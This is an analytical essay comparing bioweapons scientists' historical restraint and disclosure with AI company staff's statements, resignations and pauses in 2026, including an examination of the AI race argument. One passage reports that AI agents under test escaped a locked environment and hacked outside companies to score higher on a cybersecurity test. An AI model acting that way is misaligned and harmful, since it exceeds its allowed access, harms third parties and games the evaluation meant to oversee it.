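The physicists who opposed missile defence could make their case in newspapers and before Congress, but for much of the twentieth century, biologists who worked on weapons did so in programmes that their governments hid or denied. In *Can Scientific Codes of Conduct Deter Bioweapons?*, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin finds that very few of the tens of thousands of microbiologists employed in secret programmes in France, Japan, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union ever renounced the work. Her finding suggests caution in relying on biologists to help prevent the misuse of biology, as some security experts do, even though the profession is so close to medicine.

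*An Interview with Jeanne Guillemin*, published by Columbia University Press, explains that biologists and physicians often started biological weapons programmes as well as staffing them. Scientists at the Pasteur Institutes took part in the French programme, which began in 1922. In Canada, Frederick Banting, who won a Nobel Prize for helping to discover insulin, drew up a plan in 1939 and argued for using such weapons against German cities. Theodor Rosebury and Elvin Kabat of Columbia University wrote a comprehensive study of dangerous agents and possible defences in 1942, then joined the American programme.

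Countries have rarely used biological weapons. Guillemin attributes this to technical obstacles, the distaste of some national leaders, public protest and international treaties, and does not mention objections from the scientists who made the weapons. In Germany, Hitler refused to let enthusiastic military microbiologists develop a programme.

### How a closed laboratory changes what seems normal

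Guillemin's explanation could apply to scientists who were no more callous than most people. Each programme isolated its scientists in a guarded community where everyone they could talk to about the work was also doing it. A biologist with doubts could not tell a friend at a university about them and see how the friend reacted. If Schwitzgebel is right that most people aim to be about as good as those around them, such a biologist would have compared himself only with people who had already accepted the work.

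The scientists also thought of themselves as loyal patriots in wartime and dedicated government employees in peacetime. The French army justified its research by citing its suspicion that Germany was planning germ warfare. The leaders of the British programme believed in total war, a doctrine that made enemy cities and factories legitimate targets.

From day to day, however, the scientists were solving technical problems, and some of them stopped connecting these problems with mass killing. The size of a programme made this easier, because someone who improved one step never had to decide to attack a city. *Dual-use decision making* cites *Biopreparat*, the civilian arm of the Soviet programme, as an example of an immense joint action, spread over laboratories, factories, ministries and intelligence services.

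Biologists who succeeded in weapons programs earned the ordinary rewards of a scientific career, such as promotion, a larger laboratory and the respect of colleagues. The longer they stayed, the more they had to lose by objecting. Guillemin observes that institutions reward discovery and offer scientists practically nothing for political action.

Recruitment could explain some of the same facts. Secret programmes vet their staff, and people with strong objections may never apply. In the Soviet Union, almost all directors and deputy directors of research institutes belonged to the Communist Party, and the party had to approve their appointments. Senior scientists had therefore passed a test of conformity before they ran a weapons laboratory. The evidence in Guillemin's history is not enough to separate the effect of the laboratory on its staff from the effect of choosing them. The contrast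 between Chicago and Los Alamos is some evidence that isolation reduces dissent, because physicists of similar ability dissented less at Los Alamos, the more isolated laboratory. But the two laboratories also differed in how urgent their work was.

In a 2006 article excerpted in *Ética e armas biológicas*, Guillemin wrote that political agendas can sway biologists, like anyone else, until they "lose their moral compass". She saw both the problem and its solution in political systems.

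### Unit 731

The Japanese programme was the most isolated. Its main centre, Unit 731, was a garrison town near Harbin in occupied Manchuria. For nearly ten years, scientists from Japan's best medical schools lived there comfortably, beside their laboratories and the prisons that supplied Chinese captives for experiments. From 1939 they organised germ attacks, which struck dozens of Chinese towns and villages in the summer of 1942. Decades later, some of the scientists confessed in public. They described a blind commitment to the emperor and said they had "no feeling of apology or of doing anything bad", even when they cut open living people.

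Guillemin's mechanism cannot fully explain Unit 731. Scientists in the other four programmes were also isolated, patriotic and well rewarded, but she notes that those programmes stopped short of war crimes. The Japanese scientists had complete power over prisoners from a country their army occupied, and this probably mattered more than anything they shared with American or British biologists. The confessions come from the few who chose to speak, so they are a poor guide to what the others felt.

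### Ovchinnikov and the birth of Biopreparat

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since the late 1920s. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. At about the same time, its leaders secretly decided to build a much larger programme.

According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Yuri Ovchinnikov did a great deal to persuade Soviet leaders to fund genetic engineering for weapons. Ovchinnikov was one of the country's most brilliant biochemists and an adviser to the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had imposed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressed genetics, and Ovchinnikov wanted to catch up with the West. He apparently concluded that the leadership would pay for this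 quickly only if it produced weapons. He is supposed to have said that nobody would support scientists who offered ten drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

Zilinskas warns that the quotation may be apocryphal. But he and the historian Milton Leitenberg interviewed former weapons scientists, who nearly all agreed that Ovchinnikov had done the most to win political support. The General Staff made the decision, and Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov was the main advocate within it.

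Several of the scientists said Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in the weapons. They thought he wanted political power and money for the researchers he favoured. According to Max Perutz, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who wrote about the programme for The New York Review of Books, Ovchinnikov obtained the equivalent of about $100 million for a new institute. If these accounts are right, he used other people's fear of America to rescue his own field. The Politburo would not have listened to a less distinguished biologist.

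Biopreparat hid its weapons work behind civilian research. Christopher Davis, a British intelligence officer who later inspected some of its laboratories, counts 52 sites in *Nuclear blindness* (1999) and says that civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any of them. Biopreparat recruited a generation of scientists who in other countries would have gone into drug companies and universities.

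Estimates of the Soviet programme's workforce vary. The journalist Mark Urban (1993), in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, says Biopreparat had 25,000 employees in the 1980s. Its former deputy chief, Ken Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, told the US Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 people and that the whole programme had involved more than 60,000. Davis estimates at least 50,000, plus 15,000 at the Ministry of Defence. Most were probably not scientists, since some sites were workshops and garages.

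### What the staff knew

Managers protected the secret with layers of cover stories. They told most employees and their neighbours that an institute did civilian research. Anyone who could see that this was untrue was told that it was developing defences against enemy germs. Only a small group was officially allowed to know that the work was offensive. At one Siberian institute, about 30 of the 4,200 employees had that clearance.

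The others were probably not so ignorant. Igor Domaradskij, a microbiologist who headed Biopreparat's research council, later said that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for. But an official cover story helps someone who would rather not know, because it gives him something to tell his family and makes asking questions a breach of security.

Knowledge of the convention was patchier. Scientists at the military institutes knew about it, but Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, told Urban that he learned only after leaving the country that his work had violated a treaty. The newspaper Pravda reported in 1975 that the convention had come into force but did not print the articles that banned the weapons.

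All the former scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. Its officers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists found this a crude appeal to patriotism. Others heard that the Biological Weapons Convention was a cover for American research. In fact, President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stocks. American intelligence had fed Moscow false hints of a secret programme until 1971, but nobody has found evidence that the hints influenced the Soviet decision.

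The staff of Biopreparat thus could not check the claim that they were in an arms race. After Ypres, a British chemist could see for himself that Germany was using gas. The physicists at Los Alamos knew that scientists in Berlin had discovered fission, though not what had happened since. A biologist in a closed Soviet town had only the KGB's word. Conscience was little protection against such deception, because a conscientious scientist who believed the briefings had a stronger reason to work hard than a cynical one did.

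### Alibek and Domaradskij

Alibek, born Kanatjan Alibekov in Kazakhstan, trained as a military physician and became first deputy chief of Biopreparat in 1988, at 38. As a doctor he had sworn to do no harm, and he knew that others could use his results to kill people. In a passage quoted by Perutz, he writes that he "couldn't figure out how to reconcile this knowledge with the pleasure" he got from research.

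The first chapter of *Biohazard* (1999), the memoir Alibek wrote with the journalist Stephen Handelman, begins with a meeting at army headquarters that year. Alibek and three colonels worked out how long it would take to load long-range missiles with disease agents. They had tea, joked about Gorbachev's reforms and congratulated one another on a productive session. American cities were "abstract concepts" to him, and he does not remember "giving a moment's thought" to the fact that they had sketched a plan to kill millions of people.

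Alibek's two salaries together equalled a government minister's, and he had a driver and bodyguards. He writes that money mattered less than the status that gave his family privileges. He also gave orders to older scientists he had overtaken. He did not need to hate Americans to want these rewards, though he did believe that they had a similar programme.

Domaradskij's case shows that a scientist can spend years fighting his superiors without objecting to the work. *Biowarrior* (Domaradskij and Orent, 2003) presents him as an "inconvenient man", a nonconformist who often clashed with officials and officers. But Guillemin points to a passage in his memoirs about an interruption to his research on making a disease more dangerous. He blamed bad management and complained that his "efforts went for nothing". His complaint was about how the project was run, so it was not dissent. However, Guillemin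 chose one passage from a long book, and Domaradskij may have had other thoughts about the work.

Soviet scientists could be brave in defending the integrity of their science. While Lysenko's theories were compulsory, some directors of physics and chemistry institutes hired geneticists under false pretences so that real genetics could continue. Zilinskas reports that one leading biological centre grew out of an institute for atomic energy. Nobody in the weapons programme seems to have taken a comparable risk for the people its weapons would kill.

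### Pasechnik's defection

Guillemin writes that none of the biologists in secret programmes "risked the onerous whistle-blower role". Pasechnik is the clearest exception. In 1975, when he was 38, the authorities offered him his own institute, an unusual honour. By his account, nobody told him directly what it was for, and he discovered the aims from top-secret documents. The work began in earnest in 1980. In 1989 he defected during a business trip to Britain because he felt "disgust" with the work and wanted to help stop it.

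Davis was one of the officers who debriefed Pasechnik over several months. In Frontline's television interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, he says Western intelligence already suspected a substantial programme but lacked details about the weapons. Pasechnik revealed a huge, expensive network that had operated since the early 1970s, with weapons meant for use against whole populations. The American president and the British prime minister then authorised a joint protest to Moscow. In January 1991 a small team from the two countries inspected four Biopreparat sites.

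The inspectors were probably the first outside critics many of the staff had met, but people still did not speak openly. When Davis asked about dents in the steel door of a test chamber, his hosts said workmen had made them with a hammer while fitting the door. He thought some of the staff feared the inspectors would gather evidence against them personally under international law. Urban had slightly more success when he visited Pasechnik's old institute in December 1992, after the Russian government had admitted that the programme existed. The new director denied any part in making weapons, but one scientist whispered to Urban not to believe him.

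Pasechnik's disclosure had a large effect for the act of one man. Alibek says in Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov* that severe pressure from Britain and America after 1989 was a starting point for dismantling the programme. But he also recalls some pressure as early as 1986, when the government asked whether it could open the sites without revealing their purpose. The collapse of the Soviet Union contributed at least as much to the dismantling as Pasechnik's disclosure did. President Yeltsin banned the work in April 1992, and four months later the British and American foreign ministers wrote privately that they believed some of it was continuing without his knowledge. More recently, according to Grunden and Tuovinen, intelligence agencies have voiced concern about apparent new construction at a former Biopreparat site.

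### Alibek's defection

Alibek's disclosure is a weaker example of restraint. In January 1991 he helped host the Western inspectors and tried to fool them. That December he joined a Soviet delegation to the former American weapons sites, and his superior told him to bring back evidence that the Americans were still making weapons. He found abandoned buildings and reported that there was no programme. By his account, a general had threatened to dismiss any member who found nothing, so reporting honestly carried some risk.

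He resigned from the army in January 1992 and from his other posts in February. He told The Independent that he then returned to Kazakhstan, hoping to work for his own country, but found that its new government was also interested in biological weapons. The security services were following him by then, and he fled to the United States with his family. *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (Saxon, 2001) reported that his account confirmed Pasechnik's. His account also covered much more of the programme.

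By the autumn of 1992, however, Yeltsin had already admitted the programme's existence and banned it. Alibek's career in it was over, and his knowledge was valuable in America, where he found work with a research contractor. Perutz thought he had "merely changed to the winning side". This may be too harsh, because the Russian military was still hiding a great deal and Alibek took a real risk by leaving. But because his career was already over, his defection shows little about whether he would have given up a successful one to stop the weapons.

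Both defections count as disclosure, so Guillemin's claim is too strong as stated. She may have meant that nobody spoke out while still in a programme, which would be closer to the truth. Doing so in the Soviet Union would have been extremely dangerous. Alibek tells of an engineer named Markin who asked to retire to his mother's village. His reasons were personal, not moral, but he knew too much. He was later said to have drowned while swimming drunk, and when Alibek asked whether it had been murder, the local KGB commander dismissed the question.

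Russian chemical weapons scientists did speak out at home after the Soviet Union collapsed. *Post Soviet Sakharovs* (2016) describes how Vladimir Uglev, a leading designer, came forward in early 1993 although the government was already persecuting two others who had disclosed secret work. He relied on his immunity as an elected local councillor. His knowledge and skill had been much the same a few years earlier, so the change in what he could safely say probably explains much of his decision to speak out.

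Disclosure was rare, by a rough calculation. If the Soviet programme employed an average of 30,000 people for 20 years, the total was 600,000 person-years. Another employee of Pasechnik's institute defected in 1992, so there were at least three defectors, or about five per million person-years. That is close to the lowest rate that Grimes estimated from exposed American secrets, about four per million. At his highest rate, 245 per million, nearly 150 people would have come forward. The Soviet rate would be higher if the calculation included only people who knew enough to reveal something important.

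Pasechnik and Alibek, who both disclosed the programme, were very senior, but access and opportunity explain this well enough without any difference in conscience. A laboratory assistant knew far less about the programme, had little chance of a business trip to Britain or an official visit to America, and would have been of less interest to foreign intelligence services. The two men's seniority therefore need not mean that mastery encourages disclosure.

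### How far to trust the accounts

Almost everything known about life inside Biopreparat comes from people who worked there. Zilinskas notes that the Soviet documents remain classified, and that the military officers who ran the programme have spoken about it only to deny it. The civilian scientists who did talk weren't cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions. Sources disagree even on when Pasechnik defected, as Zilinskas gives March 1989 and most others give October or autumn.

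The witnesses also have reason to say they were deceived, since that makes them look better than admitting they knew. Pasechnik may not have heard of the convention, but as a director with access to top-secret documents, he was better placed than most to find out about it. Alibek writes that he and his colleagues were "victims of our own gullibility". He also says Soviet intelligence had no real evidence of an American programme, which raises the question of why a man in his position had not asked for any.

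Alibek also had a professional interest in the threat, since he worked on biodefence in America. British and American inspectors told Perutz that *Biohazard* contained many inaccuracies but did not exaggerate the scale of the Soviet effort. One doubtful detail is the missile plan in its first chapter, which Alibek apparently did not mention in his debriefings. American intelligence analysts do not believe such a weapon existed, although Davis writes that missiles with biological warheads were available before 1985.

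His admissions about his own state of mind are more believable because they make him look bad. If he were inventing a flattering past, he would probably have claimed to have some doubts at that meeting. Still, he wrote the book years later for American readers, and a story of moral blindness followed by awakening may have appealed to them.

### Meselson and the American renunciation

The American programme ended without a defector. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist and expert on bacterial genetics, had isolated the first restriction enzyme, a type of protein that later became a basic tool of genetic engineering. He had also studied biological warfare and campaigned against it. In September 1969 he sent a memorandum to his friend and former Harvard colleague Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. On 25 November Nixon renounced biological weapons, and in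 February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins.

Meselson argued that renouncing biological weapons would make the United States safer. An American programme would pioneer a technology that was bound to leak, and other states could then copy it. A country with nuclear weapons gained little from biological ones and had a lot to lose if poorer countries learned to make them. This reversed the race argument, much as warnings to the German army about Allied gas had done in 1915.

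The history of the Soviet programme supports his point about copying. Alibek testified that after the war it closely followed the American one, about five years behind. Rosebury, an American scientist who left the US programme after the war, questioned the military use of microbiology in *Peace or Pestilence*. But some of the Soviet scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed said his writings were the main reason Moscow expanded its programme in the 1950s, because they convinced its leaders that the weapons would be useful.

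*The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* says that Meselson's friendship with Kissinger played "a significant role" in Nixon's decision. Davis attributes the decision to a mixture of politics, secret intelligence, new technology and the Vietnam War. Guillemin adds that Nixon considered nuclear weapons a sufficient deterrent, and that protests against the use of chemicals in Vietnam had spread to biological weapons. Nixon might have reached the same decision without Meselson, though perhaps later or less completely.

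Neither access to powerful people nor the argument that the country had other weapons is enough to explain Meselson's success. Bohr had met both Roosevelt and Churchill and achieved nothing. Oppenheimer's committee argued in 1949 that the country could do without the hydrogen bomb because it had other weapons, and failed. But the Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and most Americans wanted the hydrogen bomb. In 1969 public opinion was pushing the government to give weapons up, and Meselson was asking it to abandon weapons that the president did not think it needed.

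Meselson also worked outside the closed laboratory. He could discuss biological weapons with critics, campaign in public and question official claims about the weapons' value. Neither his salary nor his reputation depended on the programme, and his expertise made his arguments hard to dismiss. But he was limiting the harm from other people's work, and he gave up far less than Pasechnik, so his success is better evidence for the value of independent experts than for restraint among builders.

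The renunciation did not persuade the Soviet Union to follow. Davis writes that Soviet leaders could not believe the United States would be foolish enough to give up its weapons, and regarded the convention as a worthless piece of paper. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a visit to former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that the tour was superficial. Sakharov had expected Stalin to respond similarly to American restraint. But Meselson's case did not depend on Soviet restraint, because American nuclear weapons would deter an attack whether or not the Soviet Union kept its word.

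Meselson later supported an international convention that would make it a crime for anyone, whatever their official position, to knowingly give substantial help to a biological weapons programme. Perutz thought the proposal deserved attention, but noted the objection that totalitarian governments may force scientists to take part by threatening their families. The threat of prosecution might deter a young biologist from joining a programme, but it could also give those already inside another reason to keep quiet, as it seems to have done for some of the people Davis met in 1991.

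## AI companies: what their staff believe and what they do

Researchers at the leading AI companies post their doubts about their work on social media under their own names, whereas a Soviet weapons biologist with doubts could hardly tell anyone. Some of these researchers believe that the technology they are building could kill everyone. If Premise 3 is right, such people will hold back. To test it, we have to separate how worried they are from what they have given up as a result.

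### The July statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of several rival companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a locked environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

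The signers thought that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that the systems' abilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked only for the means to slow down if it became necessary, though ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described this as a call to slow down.

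The list had 1,134 names on the first day and 1,171 soon afterwards. By 2 August it had 1,324, the figure the software developer Willison quoted. A copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day breaks the signatures down by employer.

| Employer | Signatures on 28 July | Share of signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
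| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

These figures do not show what share of each company's staff signed, because they come without headcounts. Anthropic's signers would be about 11 per cent of its staff if it had 5,000 employees, and about 21 per cent if it had 2,500. Google's 191 signers must be a tiny share of its workforce, though most people at Google do not build frontier AI.

Many of the signers were very senior, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google's vice-president for AI safety, Amodei, and several of Anthropic's other founders. The petition against dropping the atomic bomb on Japan had no such support from the people running the bomb project.

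That support also made signing less risky. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said around the same time that the industry might have to pace development. Of the signatories, 267 (24 per cent) signed anonymously. Meta's staff may have risked more. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked talk of "doom" on the day Meta's chief scientist signed.

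The July signers promised nothing about their own work, unlike the physicists who pledged to refuse Star Wars money. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports the criticism that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself, and finds merit in it. The signers answered that any company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. An engineer at OpenAI who would accept a slowdown could now see that hundreds of people at Anthropic would too. This is useful and may make later restraint easier, but most of the signatures express concern and don't meet the definition of restraint used here.

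### How worried the builders are

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. In September, after a colleague resigned, he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, adds that Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and was not clearly on track to get one. But he considered the risk from current models low.

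Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, concern rises with mastery, roughly as premise 2 predicts.

But Marks was giving an impression, not a count, and senior staff may be more worried for reasons other than mastery. They see unreleased models and internal test results before others do. At Anthropic, the most senior people founded the company partly because they were worried, so their rank and their concern may have the same origin. Fear of extinction also differs from moral concern for others, because people who feel it expect that they would die too.

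Surveys suggest that Hubinger's figure is high but not an outlier. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and again got a median of 5 per cent. Most respondents did not work at frontier companies, and a person's estimate of the risk is weak evidence of what they would refuse to do. Abdalla and colleagues found that worry often did not lead to refusal among computer science students.

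### Coxon and the earlier resignations

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, so he built frontier models rather than specializing in safety. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself.

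He said OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, he said, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press. He also told readers that his warning was not a marketing stunt.

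More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Several current employees of the companies then confirmed parts of what he had written. Marks and another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". Amodei said on CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. The blogger paddo, who collected these replies in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), points out that the two men agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, whereas Amodei wanted to keep training them at a more careful pace.

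Coxon's critics made some fair points. By one account, he had joined Anthropic only in July, and the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, so he had planned the publicity. Neither fact makes what he said false. Forlini (2026) complained that he did not answer the essential question of what people should do about the danger. That seems too harsh, since he suggested a temporary ban, although he could not explain in a few posts how it would work.

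His exit meets the definition of restraint. He gave up a post at one of the most successful companies in the industry before any of his shares had vested (become his to keep), and The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he decided to leave the industry. His exit was less clearly disclosure, because he revealed his colleagues' private fears but no secret project.

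Others had resigned before him. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He moved to Anthropic and later signed the July statement as one of its employees. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a warning in February 2026. When people leave for a competitor, they take their skill with them, which may be good if the competitor is more careful. But such moves do not slow the industry down, and the founders' exit added another company to the industry.

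Until 2024, OpenAI made leaving harder by asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "right to warn" letter, which asked companies not to enforce such agreements or punish people who raised concerns in public after other channels had failed. The four signers still working at OpenAI withheld their names, but two years later the company's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier* under his own name.

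### Military work

A protest in February 2026 put staff in more direct conflict with their employers. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI to use their models for these purposes. Employees of both companies published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to keep the same two limits as Anthropic.

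Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 people had signed an open letter calling for such limits. Engadget soon counted over 450 signers, almost 400 of them from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later reported nearly a thousand. By then the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", so the signers could see what might happen to a company that refused.

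This was dissent, and riskier than signing the July statement, because the signers were opposing a deal their own employers might want. They objected only to two uses of AI, not to building it or to all military contracts. They also replied to the race argument, writing that the Pentagon's strategy relied on each company's "fear that the other will give in" and would fail if employees knew where the others stood.

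### The six-week delay

The companies have also held back at times. OpenAI paused training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, then resumed under tighter controls. On 28 August it began training a much more powerful model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

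Anthropic went further in November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build its successors, as a first step towards a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. It had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay, and that its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment projects.

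The delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, estimated that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so much smaller than six weeks because the company's other research continues. Its researchers can use the time to improve the methods they will start with in January.

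The 14-day wait may matter more. Lifland's group expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks, if companies follow it throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, research would continue with the previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse.

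These estimates depend on an uncertain model of how AI will speed up its own development. They also measure only time, whereas Amodei's stated aim was better security and alignment. If 100 researchers find a serious flaw in the next model before it is built, the delay will have been worth far more than three days. Anthropic's sacrifice is harder to estimate. Six weeks matters when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but Parekh (2026) noted that the company's newly listed shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news.

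### The race argument, claim by claim

Marks gave two reasons why companies keep building something they fear: commercial pressure, and the worry that less responsible competitors will get there first. The second reason is the race argument. As AI staff usually make it, it contains four claims:

1. If we stop, a rival will build powerful AI anyway.
2. The rival will be less careful.
3. A company at the front can influence how everyone else builds it.
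4. The company will use that influence to make AI safer.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of disaster is 20 per cent if a careless company builds powerful AI first and 10 per cent if a careful one does. If a careful company enters the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20 to 15 per cent. But another strong competitor makes everyone hurry, so entering reduces the overall risk only if the hurry adds less than 5 percentage points.

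In general, entering reduces the risk only if

s < p(u − c)

where s is the risk added by the extra hurry, p is the careful company's chance of coming first, and u and c are the risks when the careless or the careful company does. Influence over rivals would improve the bargain. If the careful company's example cut its rivals' risk from 20 to 16 per cent, entering would be right as long as the hurry added less than 7 points.

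**A rival will build it anyway.** This is probably true for any single company. Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so if one company withdrew, others would soon build the technology. According to Fudan University's summary of the usual reasoning, a laboratory that pauses alone falls behind technically and commercially without making anyone safer. Axios compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by continuing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped.

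The claim is much weaker when applied to all the companies together, because governments could require them to slow down at the same time. Lifland's group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, the United States would resume, as slowly as possible, only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he supports coordination with China. They disagree largely about what governments can achieve, which expertise in training models does little to settle.

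People who believe a race is inevitable may also help to start it. In a question-and-answer session a week after he resigned, reported by 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), Coxon accused Anthropic of largely starting the latest race towards self-improving AI because its leaders thought the race was inevitable. He said this had pushed OpenAI to drop side projects such as its video generator, Sora. The German chemists at Ypres had led the Allies to use gas in much the same way. Coxon also said it is wrong to take part in such a race, even if it is inevitable. Born likewise refused to work on the atomic bomb although he knew that others would build it. Someone who judges actions only by their results will reject Coxon's moral objection.

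**The rival is less careful.** Coxon's own account gives this claim some support, because he had worked at both companies and thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger better. The most serious known incident, the hacking in July, involved OpenAI's agents. The rivals that most worry Amodei are authoritarian governments. He told CNN that if Anthropic went too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology.

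However, every company can say this about its competitors, and they cannot all be right. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that similar though less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. In February the company also removed from its safety policy a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. It argued that less cautious rivals would dominate if it paused alone. A company that relaxes its rules because its rivals are careless becomes somewhat less careful itself. In the invented example, if competition raised the careful company's risk from 10 to 18 per cent, entering the race would be right only if the extra hurry added less than 1 percentage point of risk.

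Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan clearly on track to align superintelligence. A company without such a plan may be more careful than a rival and still be dangerous.

**Being ahead gives a company influence.** Amodei calls his strategy the "Race to the Top". When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both responded favourably to his September essay. Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and the White House later backed similar steps.

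This is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from Amodei, and employers may copy a practice that is popular with recruits but not one that would make them give up a lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. His larger objection is that a company racing to superintelligence to lead on safety encourages others to race too. Amodei grants that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that the Race to the Top still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz concludes that a company could lead on safety from second place. Whether he is right depends on how much influence a company loses by being second, which nobody has measured.

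The same claim is vaguer when made about countries. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which abilities a lead would involve, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks why Americans should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant.

**The company will use its influence.** Anthropic can point to decisions that put it at a disadvantage. It refused the Pentagon's demands and received the supply-chain label, and it delayed a training run. Amodei says the company has given up revenue or much of its lead "at many points" and would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

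The record is still mixed. Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei wants the law to require, and the company dropped its pledge to halt. Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that goes against its own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, takes Amodei's concern seriously but objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly when the man proposing the rules runs the company that is winning and preparing to sell shares. A promise to stop if the evidence changes is also hard to rely on, since only Rotblat is known to have left Los Alamos on moral grounds when the German threat disappeared.

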